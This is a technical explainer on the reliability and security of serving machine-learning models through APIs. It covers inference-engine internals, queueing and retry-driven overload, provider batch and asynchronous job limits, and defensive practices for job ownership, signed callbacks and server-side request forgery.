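# Safety and reliability risks of machine-learning APIs in production

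## How a model is served through an API

A machine-learning API (application programming interface) lets a program send inputs to a trained model on a remote server and receive its outputs. The model may score a card payment for fraud or write a page of text. The calling program has the API's network address and usually a secret key, but no copy of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their large language models this way, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out servers where customers can run their own models. Many organisations also download a model whose weights (the numbers that training produced) are public, and run an API for their own staff or products.

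Serving a model through an API is convenient, but it concentrates risk. Many customers' requests share the same machines and often the same memory, and strangers may be able to reach the server. When the server stops, every product that depends on it stops too. Most of the ways serving can go wrong depend on what happens to a request after a client sends it and before the answer comes back.

### From the client to the GPU and back

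A client queries a language model by sending an ordinary web message to an endpoint, a network address where a server accepts one kind of request. The message specifies a model and includes a credential and a prompt (the text the model should respond to). It may also limit the length of the response.

A request usually goes first to a gateway, which checks credentials, applies limits and routes requests. If a request is refused, the client receives an error code. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, code 401 means there is a problem with the key, such as an expired key, and 429 means the client has exceeded a rate or spending limit. Cloudflare, a network company whose machines handle requests before they reach Anthropic's API servers, rejects ordinary requests larger than 128 megabytes with code 413.

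The inference engine runs behind the gateway, where it loads the model and computes its outputs. vLLM is a common open-source engine for language models. Its *Architecture Overview* describes how it divides the work among separate processes. An API server process handles web traffic, converts text into tokens and sends results back. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often part of a word. An engine core process runs the scheduler and manages memory. Each GPU, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, has its own worker process. A server that spreads one copy of a model over four GPUs therefore runs six processes. vLLM can accept web requests by itself, so an operator doesn't have to put a gateway in front of it.

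*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes how the engine's code handled a request as of August 2025. The API server gives the request an identifier and tokenises the prompt. If several copies of the engine are running, the server picks the one with the lowest load score, which is four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones. The request then joins a queue, which is served in order of arrival unless the operator has set priorities. The engine repeats a cycle in which the scheduler selects the requests to run, the GPU runs the model once, and the engine adds the new tokens to each answer and checks whether any answer is complete. An answer is complete when the model produces an end token, when the text contains a stop phrase that the client chose, or when it reaches the length cap. The engine then frees the memory used for the request, and the API server returns the text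 with a count of the tokens used.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

The GPU handles each request in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. The GPU's arithmetic speed limits this phase, and one long prompt can keep a whole GPU busy, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) notes. In decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. Memory speed limits this phase because each step has to read all the model's weights from memory to do fairly little arithmetic. Queueing and prefill make up most of the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, while decode determines how fast the rest arrives.

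Without some form of memory, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The KV cache prevents this by keeping intermediate results (called keys and values, hence the name) for every token of every running request. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the size of a request's share, which for each token comes to:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

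The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel parts of the mechanism that relates tokens to each other. A model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2-byte numbers needs about 147 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens occupies almost 1.5 gigabytes of GPU memory for as long as it runs.

A request's share of memory grows with every token the model writes. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) points out, in discussing scheduling, that the server cannot predict how many tokens there will be. Older engines wasted a lot of memory on fragments that no request could use. vLLM allocates memory in small blocks, by default of 16 tokens each, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. This has cut the waste to under 4% in most cases. When the blocks run out, the engine either makes new requests wait or evicts a running one and recomputes its cache later. One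 customer's long answer can therefore delay another customer's request.

Engines process many requests together because reading all the weights to produce one token for one user would be a poor use of an expensive chip. Early systems formed a fixed group and admitted no new requests until the longest answer in it was complete. *GAUSS* (2026) describes how this left the places of short requests idle once they finished. A research system called Orca introduced continuous batching, the method engines now use, in which requests can join or leave the running group after each generated token. Engines also split long prompts into chunks and process these between decode steps, because a long prefill would otherwise delay other users' next tokens. Larger groups raise total output per second, but past a certain size each user's answer slows down.

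The GPU processes different customers' requests together. As Gordic explains, vLLM joins the tokens of all running requests into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to keep each request from drawing on the others' text. By default, if two prompts begin with the same passage, vLLM also reuses the cached blocks from the first for the second. The separation between customers' data therefore depends largely on software bookkeeping, which is hard to get right under heavy load.

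Much of this applies only to language models. An image classifier or a fraud model typically computes its answer in a single pass, without a decode phase or KV cache, though it still sits behind a gateway and a queue.

### Four ways to call a model

In a synchronous call, the connection stays open until the full answer returns. This is the simplest kind of call to program, but it is fragile when answers are slow because some networks drop idle connections. Anthropic's client library checks that non-streaming requests are not expected to take more than ten minutes. At OpenAI, a client cancels a synchronous call by closing the connection.

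A streaming call is a synchronous call in which the server sends the answer piece by piece as the model produces it. The reader sees text almost at once, and the connection is never idle for long. A web server normally reports success or failure in a status code at the start of its reply, but a streaming server has to send that code before the model has produced the answer. An error can therefore occur partway through the answer, after the server has reported success, and software that checks only the status code will treat the incomplete answer as complete.

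With an asynchronous job, the server accepts the request immediately, puts it in a queue and lets the client collect the answer later. OpenAI has a background mode for tasks that take several minutes. The first reply contains an identifier, and the client then polls, or checks the job's status every few seconds, until it is no longer "queued" or "in progress". The client can instead register a callback, an address of its own that OpenAI notifies when the answer is ready. With AWS's *Asynchronous inference*, which suits any kind of model, the client places its input in a storage bucket, AWS returns an identifier and the location where the result will appear, and processing may take up to an hour. OpenAI also lets a client stream a background job and resume from the last piece received if the connection drops, although the time to first token is currently longer than in a synchronous call.

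A batch job is an asynchronous job that holds many requests and has a deadline measured in hours. Anthropic's *Batch processing* allows up to 100,000 requests in one batch at half the normal price. Most batches finish within an hour, and requests that have not reached the model after 24 hours expire. Because a batch runs many requests at once, it can go slightly over the spending limit the customer set.

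Running a request as a job instead of a synchronous call changes the risks as well as the wait. If the client crashes, the job keeps using the GPU until it finishes or someone cancels it. The server also has to store the job's data. OpenAI keeps the data of a background response for roughly ten minutes, even for customers whose contracts otherwise rule out retention, and Anthropic stores the inputs and outputs of a batch for up to 29 days. Anyone who can read the storage location can read the answer, so the stored result needs its own protection. Queueing arithmetic determines how each type of request behaves under overload.

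### The two meanings of "asynchronous"

Engineers use "asynchronous" in two largely unrelated senses, and mixing them up leads to a lot of confused advice about model APIs.

"Asynchronous" can describe the server's code. *Concurrency and async / await*, part of the manual for FastAPI, a Python framework for web APIs, describes asynchronous code as code that can do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a database or a client on a bad connection. This lets one process handle many open connections. vLLM's web server works this way, with an asynchronous wrapper around the engine. A client that sends it an ordinary request still waits on an open connection for the answer, so the call is synchronous.

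The other meaning of "asynchronous" is that the client doesn't have to keep the connection open while it waits for the result. In Microsoft's *Asynchronous Request-Reply pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, the server immediately replies with code 202, "Accepted", and an address where the client can ask for the result. The guide distinguishes this from a synchronous call that the client's code makes in a non-blocking way, which only looks asynchronous. In the terms used for the four call types, only a call answered with 202 is an asynchronous job.

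Asynchronous code lets a server handle other requests while one is waiting, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. FastAPI's manual compares computation to cleaning a large, dirty house, where taking turns between rooms doesn't finish the job sooner because no time is spent waiting, and only more cleaners would help. Running a model is this kind of work, so marking an endpoint's function as asynchronous adds no GPU capacity. It may make matters worse, because a long computation inside such a function blocks every other request in the same process. vLLM avoids this blocking by running the engine in a separate process from the web server.

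### What sets these APIs apart from ordinary web APIs

Microsoft says the usual target response time for a web API is about 100 milliseconds or less, while Anthropic warns that a single answer of 300,000 tokens can take over an hour. Costs also vary widely. In Anthropic's sample batch, Claude Opus 5.5 answers a 10-token greeting with 34 tokens. At the batch price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that exchange costs about $0.0004. A 300,000-token answer from the same model costs $3, roughly 8,000 times as much, but the gateway treats each as one valid request.

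The length of a prompt does not show how much computation the request will need. OpenAI's sample request for background mode is a nine-word prompt for a very long novel. A cap on answer length limits the worst case, but it does not predict how much computation a given request will use. A limit on requests per minute is a poor guide to load when one request can use thousands of times as much computation as another. Requests to ordinary web services, such as database searches, also vary in the computation they need, but the range is seldom as wide, and clients can seldom choose so freely how much to use.

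Every answer from a model is also a sample of the product the provider sells, whereas an account balance returned by a bank's API reveals little about the bank's software. A client with enough samples can train its own model on them (distillation) or, more generally, try to recover the original's parameters or behaviour (model extraction). Some APIs return probabilities along with the text, which reveal more per answer. Each query a client sends for these purposes can look like normal use.

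The third difference is that valid requests can cause failures in combination. This is the least intuitive difference for people who come from web security, where much of the work is rejecting malformed input. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang, with combinations of requests that the documentation allows. Some combinations put one user's data into another's answer, and others stalled unrelated users' requests or crashed the server. A filter that inspects requests one by one would have missed these failures because they depended on which requests ran together and when.

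### Four attackers

Servers fail often enough with no attacker involved. Where somebody does intend harm, what they can do depends mostly on what they hold.

A paying client has a valid account and sends only requests that the API permits. This is the attacker that both Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assume, and it is an uncomfortable one for a provider, because the gateway is supposed to let such a person in. A paying client can try to copy the model, exhaust the shared memory, or learn about other users from delays in its own answers. The main restraint is the bill: as Wang and colleagues observe, an attack that costs its author money for every token is worth mounting only if the damage is greater. (Getting a model to produce harmful content is a separate problem, one of model behaviour.)

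A stranger can reach the server but has no account. A well-run gateway gives them little more than a refusal. The danger arises when the operator has left out the credential check, or when a flaw in the software lets a request do damage before the check runs.

Many model APIs use a bearer credential, a secret such as an API key that gives access to whoever holds it. The gateway therefore cannot distinguish someone using a stolen key from its owner. A thief with a working key can do everything a paying client can, and has no financial reason to limit use because the owner gets the bill. The key may also give access to stored results from earlier jobs.

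An eavesdropper on the network only watches the traffic between client and server. Encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of each packet, and a streaming call produces a long series of packets as the model generates its response. A side channel leaks information through timing, size or resource use instead of through the answer itself. A paying client can also exploit side channels by timing its own requests on a server it shares with others.

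## What queueing theory predicts for synchronous and asynchronous endpoints

Requests reach a model server at irregular times and need varying amounts of work, so some of them wait even when the server is fast enough on average. Queueing theory predicts how long they wait. Its simplest formulas use the arrival rate λ (lambda) and the service rate μ (mu), which is the number of requests per second that the server completes when it is never idle. The load is λ divided by μ.

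### Delay near full load

Little's law relates the average number of requests in a system, L, to the average time each one spends there, W:

L = λW

Both quantities cover waiting requests as well as those in progress. The law holds for any order of service and any mix of short and long requests, provided that the long-run averages converge, so it does not apply to a queue that keeps growing. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of a server that receives 100 messages a second and takes 100 milliseconds to process each, so it has 10 in progress on average. If the time per message rises to 10 seconds, the server has 1,000 in progress and may run out of threads.

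Predicting W from the load takes stronger assumptions. The standard single-server formula is:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The M/M/1 queueing model describes a server that handles one request at a time, with an unlimited queue and independent random arrivals. Service times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and every request stays until the server completes it. The arrival rate must be below the service rate, or the queue grows without limit.

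If a model takes 2 seconds per request on average, μ is 0.5 per second. At 80% load, a request spends 10 seconds in the system, 8 of them waiting. Raising the load to 95% increases traffic by less than a fifth but quadruples the time in the system to 40 seconds.

Uneven requests lengthen the wait further. Kingman's formula, an approximation for more general queues, multiplies the exponential model's wait by (a² + s²)/2, where a and s are the standard deviations of the gaps between arrivals and of the service times, each divided by its mean. Both equal 1 in the exponential model. If the service times' standard deviation is three times their mean, the wait at 80% load rises from 8 seconds to 40 with no extra traffic. This matters for language models, where one valid request can take thousands of times as much computation as another.

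### Timeouts and retries

If this server takes requests in order of arrival, the chance that a request takes longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)t). With a 60-second client timeout, about 0.25% of requests time out at 80% load and about 22% at 95% load.

Many client libraries then send the call again. If each failed call gets one retry and the server keeps working on the abandoned original, the load rises from 0.475 requests per second to about 0.58, or 116% of capacity. The queue now grows, so more calls time out, and once all of them do, demand reaches 190% of capacity. The GPU stays busy, but mostly with calls that clients have abandoned. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* distinguishes throughput, the total number of requests sent to a server per second, from goodput, the part that the server answers correctly and soon enough to be useful. Here retries raise throughput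 while goodput falls towards zero.

Default timeouts can make a server more likely to work on requests that clients have abandoned. According to Databricks' *Debug model serving timeouts*, its MLflow client times out after 120 seconds by default and retries, while the serving endpoint allows a request 597 seconds. Unless the disconnection stops the work, the server could spend almost eight more minutes on the abandoned request.

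### How an overload outlasts its cause

At 80% load the example server normally keeps up, because so few calls time out that retries add almost nothing. If a short surge leaves 40 requests in the queue, however, a new arrival waits about 80 seconds, which is past its timeout. Soon clients are sending every call twice, which raises demand to 160% of capacity, and the queue keeps growing even though the original traffic has returned to normal. The growth would stop only if the original traffic dropped below half of capacity or an operator cleared the queue.

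Researchers call this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that a plain single-server queue without retries has no such state. They simulated a server that could handle 10 requests per second and normally received 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. After a 200-second spike to 20 requests per second, the queue was still full ten minutes later. When they cut traffic to 8 requests per second, the server recovered quickly.

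A server at 95% load has little spare capacity, so an example at half load is more worrying. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server with the same capacity but only 5 requests per second, a five-second timeout and five retries. After ten minutes at 15 requests per second, the server stayed overloaded if its queue could hold 150 requests but recovered if the limit was 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to serve, so every answer comes after the timeout, whereas 35 requests take 3.5 seconds.

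In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that appeared to fit this pattern. Retries sustained more than half of them, and operators shed load in over 55% of the recoveries. Companies tend to publish reports only on severe incidents, so these figures don't show how common such failures are overall.

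In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) reproduced the failure in vLLM with three open models, each on one H100 GPU. Calls arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second pulse at 270%. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, so four attempts per call could raise the normal traffic to 240% of capacity. With retries off, all three models recovered within the 12 minutes after the pulse. With retries on and no cancellation, clients received no answers to calls that arrived in those 12 minutes. The traffic was synthetic, and the timeout was stricter than some defaults. OpenAI's Python library retries twice and applies its ten-minute limit to each wait for more data, so a stream that keeps producing text never reaches the limit.

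### Breaking the retry loop

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt. Jitter randomly varies the wait so that clients that failed at the same time don't all retry at the same time. *FailureAtlas* (2026) recommends both for AI agents, whose fixed-interval retries during a provider outage can repeatedly use up the provider's rate limit. In the model in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), exponential backoff removes the retry storm. Serving original requests before retries also removes it, without backoff's added delay. However, clients in that model retry forever. If each client instead makes a fixed number of retries and new calls keep arriving, backoff postpones the extra load without reducing it.

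A retry budget reduces the extra load from retries by limiting them to a share of first attempts. If first attempts use 80% of the example server's capacity, a 10% budget keeps the total load at or below 88%. If they use 95%, the total can still reach 104.5%, so a retry budget can't replace spare capacity.

In Zhang and Wang's tests, cancelling abandoned requests when clients disconnected never restored service on its own while retries were enabled. Clients received answers to only 12–38% of the calls they made after the pulse. Scheduler traces for one of the models suggest that service did not recover because each cancelled call went to the back of the queue as a retry, waited almost two minutes, and typically began prefill less than half a second before its deadline. Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens vLLM computed were for requests it later aborted.

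A 10% retry budget restored service on all three models, though many calls from the pulse still went unanswered. Zhang and Wang got the best delivery from coalescing, in which a proxy attaches a retry to the original request if it is still running. Every call from the pulse onward then got an answer, though some answers were late. Immediate cancellation removed this benefit by stopping the original work before the retry could attach to it, and a ten-second delay before cancelling restored it.

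Load shedding means refusing excess requests early so that the accepted ones finish before their timeouts. Yanacek also recommends that clients send their deadlines with each request, so that the server can use little compute on requests it can't finish in time. Some production evidence supports shedding. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes a classifier service with recurring bursts of timeouts. In one burst, two copies of the server timed out on every request for minutes. After its operators capped the number of requests per server, the service went 151 hours without a timeout, counting from the first refused request. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, but a second customer's traffic showed the same sequence six weeks later.

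### Backlogs in asynchronous queues

A long wait doesn't cause a connection timeout for an asynchronous job, but the work still has to be done. If jobs arrive at twice the example server's capacity for ten minutes, 600 arrive and the server completes 300. The other 300 remain in the queue, and the time to clear them is:

backlog / (μ − λ)

When load returns to 80%, the spare capacity is 0.1 jobs per second, so clearing the backlog takes 50 minutes. At 95% load it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. About 1,200 new jobs arrive during the 50-minute recovery and are also delayed, even though the surge is over. The delay peaks at ten minutes, just as the surge ends, and then shrinks slowly.

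Agarwal (2026), in *Async inference in practice*, describes a vendor's test of a video-indexing service at 5 to 10 times its capacity. The service queued excess jobs instead of refusing them. It lost none of about 67,000 jobs, but they took longer to complete. This works well for an overnight archive but poorly for a user waiting for the result.

With a limit on queue length, the server again refuses some jobs. If the example queue holds at most 60 jobs, the server turns away about 240 during the surge, but no accepted job waits much more than two minutes and the backlog clears within ten minutes. Job expiry removes jobs whose results would come too late to be useful. Priorities change which jobs wait longest without reducing the total delay. For example, an operator might serve new jobs first and move older ones to a side queue. The Amazon Builders' Library describes all of these methods.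 It also describes per-customer limits, which are useful because one customer's surge can otherwise delay everyone who shares the queue. It recommends tracking the age of queued messages, because operators who only count failed jobs notice the problem too late.

Asynchronous queues can also have a form of retry storm. Amazon's queue service gives a job to a second worker if the first doesn't finish or report progress within a set time. When overload slows the workers past that limit, several run the same job at once, which slows them further. Workers can prevent this by sending regular progress signals or stopping when the time runs out.

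### When a handler blocks the event loop

Asynchronous web code creates a queue that is easier to overlook. A long computation blocks the event loop, the part of the server that switches between connections, so other requests have to wait. FastAPI runs handlers declared with `async def` directly on the loop and those declared with plain `def` in a separate pool of threads. The choice is easy to get wrong because an ordinary function called by an `async def` handler also runs on the loop.

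InvokeAI's *Blocking Work in API Routes*, a guide for developers of an image-generation program, says that blocking the event loop freezes the whole application, often halfway through generating an image. Moving the work to threads keeps the loop free, but the pool has 40 threads by default, so a forty-first simultaneous slow request has to wait, and so does any credential check that needs a thread. The guide also warns that timing only the slow endpoint won't reveal the problem. A useful test measures how long other requests take while the slow one is running.

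Those other requests include health checks. Kubernetes, a system that runs and supervises programs on groups of machines, can send each program a regular "liveness probe" and restart it after repeated failures. If probes queue behind the example server's computations at 80% load, they wait 8 seconds on average. If the probe is strict, Kubernetes will restart servers that are only busy.

In *Uvicorn failing to reply to healthchecks on K8s*, the developer nhabbash reported this kind of failure in a FastAPI service that did heavy computation in an asynchronous handler. With 16 worker processes, one was almost always free to answer the health probe. After the service moved to a simpler setup that relied on Kubernetes for scaling, long requests sometimes led Kubernetes to kill the server. The developer suspected that probes were queueing behind other work, but the discussion didn't establish the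 cause.

A restart during overload removes capacity when the service most needs it. If four servers each run at 80% load and one restarts, the load on the other three rises to 107%, and clients whose connections broke may add to it by retrying. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* warns that badly designed probes can cause cascading failures this way. It is safer to run the model in a separate process, as vLLM does, and to restart only servers that cannot recover by themselves.

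### Where the simple model breaks for batched GPUs

The single-server formula assumes one request at a time, but an inference engine runs many together, so the formula can greatly underestimate latency. In Zhang and Wang's measurements, the engine's capacity with one model was 2.78 calls per second. At 1.52 calls per second, the formula predicts an average of 0.8 seconds per call, but the measured median was 4.5 seconds. Each call takes several seconds even when there is no queue, and the engine reaches its capacity by running calls at the same time. Little's law still applies and implies roughly seven calls in progress at that load.

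Capacity itself depends on the KV cache. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, derive a service rate from memory:

μ = M / (b × G)

A server can complete at most μ = M/(bG) requests per second, where M is the number of tokens that fit in the cache and b is the time in seconds for one step of the model. To get G, add up the tokens a request holds in memory at each step it runs, then average that total over all requests. For a prompt of s tokens and an answer of o tokens, the total is roughly o × (s + o/2) if prefill takes few steps. With room for 400,000 tokens, steps of 0.05 seconds and 1,000-token prompts, a server can complete about 12.8 requests per second if answers have 500 tokens, but only 5.3 if they have 1,000. Capacity falls by more than half because longer answers hold more memory for more steps. Nie and colleagues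 prove that any arrival rate above μ overloads the server under every scheduling policy, and that rates slightly below it are stable under common policies. Their predictions were typically within 10% on real GPUs.

Their proof assumes the engine can move overflowing cache data to ordinary memory with no overhead. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) examines what happens when the engine has to evict requests and redo their work. An engine that checks only current memory use may admit a group of requests that fit now but won't fit after they have grown. If all the answers have the same length, the requests reach their largest size together, and the resulting cycle of evictions can cut throughput by almost half. In simulations, backlogs built up at arrival rates that the server could have sustained without evictions. Limiting how many requests start at each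 step helped, as did mixing requests with different answer lengths. Capacity estimates that ignore evictions are therefore likely to be too high for services that produce many answers of the same length, such as automated moderation.

A batched server can also get stuck in a slow state without any retries. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, studied AI agents, which call a model repeatedly and resend a growing conversation each time. Prefill for a typical call takes about 0.15 seconds if the earlier part of the conversation is still in the cache, and about 2 seconds if it isn't. By Little's law, slower service means more sessions are open at once. Their conversations then push each other out of the cache, which slows service further.

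Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests on vLLM at about 70% of capacity, adding a five-minute burst of extra sessions to one run in each pair. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst degraded, and it stayed degraded to the end. The share of prompt tokens found in the cache fell from about 95% to about 10%, and throughput roughly halved. In two other pairs, even the run without the burst degraded, so the system was already somewhat unstable at this load. A retry budget would not have helped, because there were no retries to limit. In a matched comparison on seven collapsed runs, slowing the admission of new sessions restored only one, while suspending some active sessions so that the rest fitted in the cache restored all seven within minutes.

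## What provider documentation and load tests show about asynchronous endpoints

With an asynchronous job, overload causes a longer wait instead of a broken connection. Providers limit how long a job can wait, how large it can be, and how long its result stays available. These limits vary widely between similar services, and a client written for the wrong limit can lose hours of work.

### Documented limits

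Amazon SageMaker, the AWS service for hosting models, allows much more time for asynchronous calls than for synchronous ones. A customer's model must answer a synchronous call within 60 seconds but can take up to an hour on an asynchronous job. The default for asynchronous jobs is 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Invoke an Asynchronous Endpoint*, so a client with longer jobs has to raise the limit in each request. Jobs also expire after six hours in the queue unless the client sets a different limit, according to AWS's *invoke_endpoint_async*, so in a long backlog some may never reach the model.

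OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run batch jobs at half the normal price. Google's *Batch API* covers the company's Gemini models, and OpenAI's *Batches* lists the calls for creating, checking and cancelling a batch. The three companies' limits compare with SageMaker's as follows:

| Type of job | Largest input | Time limit | How long results last | Can the client cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
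| SageMaker asynchronous job (AWS) | 1 GB | 1 hour of processing at most, after up to 6 hours in the queue by default | Until the customer deletes them from its storage | No, but it can set expiry times |
| Batch at OpenAI | 50,000 requests or 200 MB | 24 hours | The client can set an expiry date | Yes |
| Batch at Anthropic | 100,000 requests or 256 MB | 24 hours | 29 days from the batch's creation | Yes |
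| Batch at Google | 2 GB as a file, or under 20 MB inside the request | 24-hour target, expiry after 48 hours | 6 weeks by default | Yes, which stops new requests from starting |

Batch time limits work differently across providers. When a Google batch expires, the client gets no results, so Google suggests splitting large batches. Anthropic lets the client download results after 24 hours even if some requests have expired, and notes that more requests expire when demand is high. OpenAI offers only a 24-hour window, which its *Batch API FAQ* describes as an aim. Google's batch guide gives 48 hours for expiry, but its *Webhooks* page describes the expiry notification as meaning that a batch didn't finish within 24 hours. Reading a job's status is safer than inferring it from the elapsed time.

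Batches also delay error messages. Anthropic validates each request's settings after accepting the batch, and reports errors only when the whole batch has ended. One wrong setting copied into 100,000 requests might therefore go unnoticed for hours. Anthropic recommends trying a request as an ordinary call first. At Google, a batch job can succeed even when some of its requests fail, so the client has to check the number of failures as well as the job's status.

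Anthropic's *Batches* also notes that results may come back in a different order from the requests. If a company puts many customers' requests in one batch and matches the answers by position, it could send one customer's answer to another. Anthropic and Google both let the client label each request, and they return the label with the answer.

In background mode, OpenAI keeps trying to deliver callbacks for up to 72 hours, but it keeps some responses for only ten minutes. If the client's receiver is down for half an hour, the notification will still arrive, but the answer may be gone.

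### Cancelled and stuck jobs

Users sometimes report behavior that differs from a service's documentation. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, clients can cancel only background responses through the API. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, described cancelling such a job within a second of starting it. Its status was "cancelled" at first, but a few minutes later it was "completed" and the response was available. In *Background mode requests stuck in ‘in_progress’ for 30+ minutes*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another user reported jobs that stayed unfinished for over half an hour when the same prompt normally took two or three minutes.

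These individual complaints don't show how often such failures happen. OpenAI has confirmed at least one fault specific to this type of call. Its *Responses API errors when using background mode* (2026) records errors on 13 March 2026 that ended within 25 minutes of the first public notice.

A client can protect itself fairly easily by setting its own deadline for each job and ignoring results from jobs it has cancelled. Resubmitting a stuck job is riskier because the original may still finish, leaving the client with two results and possibly two charges.

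### A load test of Ray Serve

Independent measurements of asynchronous endpoints are scarce. The most detailed recent measurement is the video-indexing test that Agarwal described. Anyscale, the company behind Ray Serve, a system for running models on groups of machines, ran the test on its own product and published it in August 2026.

The service received 50 requests per second for 20 minutes, with spikes to 100. Each job downloaded a video and ran a model that converts images into numbers for search. This took one or two seconds, excluding time in the queue. The service started with one GPU and could add three more. Agarwal then repeated the test on SageMaker with the same traffic, model and type of GPU. SageMaker's asynchronous endpoints run everything in one container, so Agarwal merged Ray Serve's CPU and GPU stages to make the comparison fairer.

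Neither Ray Serve nor SageMaker lost any jobs, and both accepted new ones in about 12 milliseconds at the median. Ray Serve had all four GPUs running after about 155 seconds, compared with 589 for SageMaker. Once the queue was empty, the fastest release of idle GPUs took about 5 seconds on Ray Serve and 104 on SageMaker. Part of the difference is that Ray Serve checks the queue directly for a backlog, while SageMaker's scaling relies on a measurement that updates once a minute.

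Agarwal describes the scale-up times as close, although they differ almost fourfold. At this level of overload, the difference has only a small effect on waiting times. An overload of 5 to 10 times implies that four GPUs could handle about 10 jobs per second. At that rate, the 67,000 jobs take almost two hours, and the last to arrive wait about 90 minutes. Running on one GPU instead of four for an extra seven minutes would add only five or six minutes to that wait.

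The test is good evidence that both queues can hold a large backlog, but weaker evidence about other problems. The jobs were short and none failed on either system, so the test did not show how either handles a job that keeps crashing. A vendor also has an interest in choosing a workload and a competitor that suit its product.

Shutting down all GPUs when the queue is empty saves money but adds a further delay. Barking Iguana's *When Inference Takes Minutes* (2026), a blog post written with help from a language model, puts the wait for a GPU server to start on SageMaker at 5 to 10 minutes. Agarwal's 589 seconds is at the upper end of that range, and most of it was spent obtaining machines.

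### Job ownership and stored results

The client collects the result of an asynchronous job in a separate request, so the server has to check that the caller is allowed to access that job. It should do this for every request to read the job's status, download its result or cancel it. Long random job identifiers are harder to guess, but they tend to end up in logs and support tickets, so they can't replace the check.

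Providers don't always restrict an API key to the jobs submitted with it. At Anthropic, any key in a workspace (a division of a customer's account) can list all of that workspace's batches and download their results. This is convenient for a team, but someone who steals one key can read up to 29 days of results from other keys' jobs. Giving each product its own workspace limits which results a stolen key can expose.

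Agarwal's sample code shows how an ownership bug could arise. The client supplies an identifier for each video, and the worker skips any video whose identifier it has already marked as done. This works for a single customer, but if two customers chose the same identifier, the service would skip the second customer's video and might return the first customer's data to the second. The code is a simplified demonstration. A service with many customers could prevent this by combining the identifier with the customer's account.

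Stored results also need protection, because SageMaker's signature check covers requests to start a job, not the storage bucket. SageMaker writes error output to a separate location, which needs the same protection because an error message can quote the input. A client can keep fewer copies by sending inputs of up to 128,000 bytes inside the request instead of uploading them first, and by deleting results soon after collecting them. Anthropic doesn't offer batches under its zero-retention arrangement, so a customer that can't allow any storage has to use ordinary calls.

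Applications often give users a temporary download link instead of access to the bucket. The link is a bearer credential, so the application should create it only after checking that the user owns the job, and should make it expire within minutes. A user whose link has expired can request another.

### Signed callbacks and replays

To receive callbacks, a client has to open an address to the internet. Anyone who finds the address can send it a false message that a job has finished. To guard against this, OpenAI and Google sign their callbacks under the Standard Webhooks specification.

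Usually, the provider and the client share a secret. The provider joins the message's identifier, time and text, uses the secret to compute a code from the result, and sends the code with the message. The client repeats the calculation on the exact bytes it received and rejects the message if the codes differ. For callback addresses that a client sets for a single job, Google instead signs with a private key and the client checks the signature with Google's public key, so they don't need a shared secret.

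A signature doesn't stop a replay, in which an attacker records a genuine callback and sends it again. Google therefore tells clients to reject callbacks more than five minutes old. The attacker can't change the time because Google signs it along with the rest of the callback. However, Google's Java and Go examples for callbacks with a shared secret check the signature but not the age, so a developer who copies them has to add the age check. Anthropic's *Webhooks* describes one function that verifies a callback and another that reads it without verification, and recommends the first.

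OpenAI's callback for a finished response contains the response's identifier but not its text, and Google's contains a pointer to the result. The client then fetches the answer with its own credentials. This limits what someone could achieve by forging a callback, as long as the client ignores identifiers of jobs it didn't submit.

Secrets leak, so clients also need a way to replace them. Google can revoke the old secret immediately or keep it valid for 24 more hours. During a routine replacement, the overlap keeps callbacks working while the client updates its servers, but after a leak it would give the attacker another day to use the old secret.

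### Callbacks to internal addresses

Callbacks also create a risk for the provider, because its server sends a message to an address someone else chose. An attacker could supply the address of an internal system that only the provider's machines can reach. This is a form of server-side request forgery, a flaw also found elsewhere in model-serving software.

An operator that offers callbacks should look up the IP address for the callback URL's hostname and refuse to connect if the address belongs to a private network. The server then has to connect to the address it checked, since an attacker can change where the hostname points between the check and the connection. Redirects can also bypass the check, because a harmless public address can forward the request to an internal one. OpenAI doesn't follow redirects and treats them as failed deliveries. Sending callbacks from machines with no access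 to internal systems is a good second defence if one of these checks fails.

### Duplicate deliveries and crashing jobs

If a client processes a callback but its confirmation gets lost, the provider sends the callback again. Google retries for 24 hours, and OpenAI also occasionally sends duplicates because of internal faults. Microsoft advises clients to record message identifiers and to confirm a repeated message without acting on it again. The client should keep each identifier for at least as long as the provider retries, which is three days at OpenAI. It should also save the identifier in the same database transaction as the work, because otherwise a crash between the two steps can make it do the work twice or skip it.

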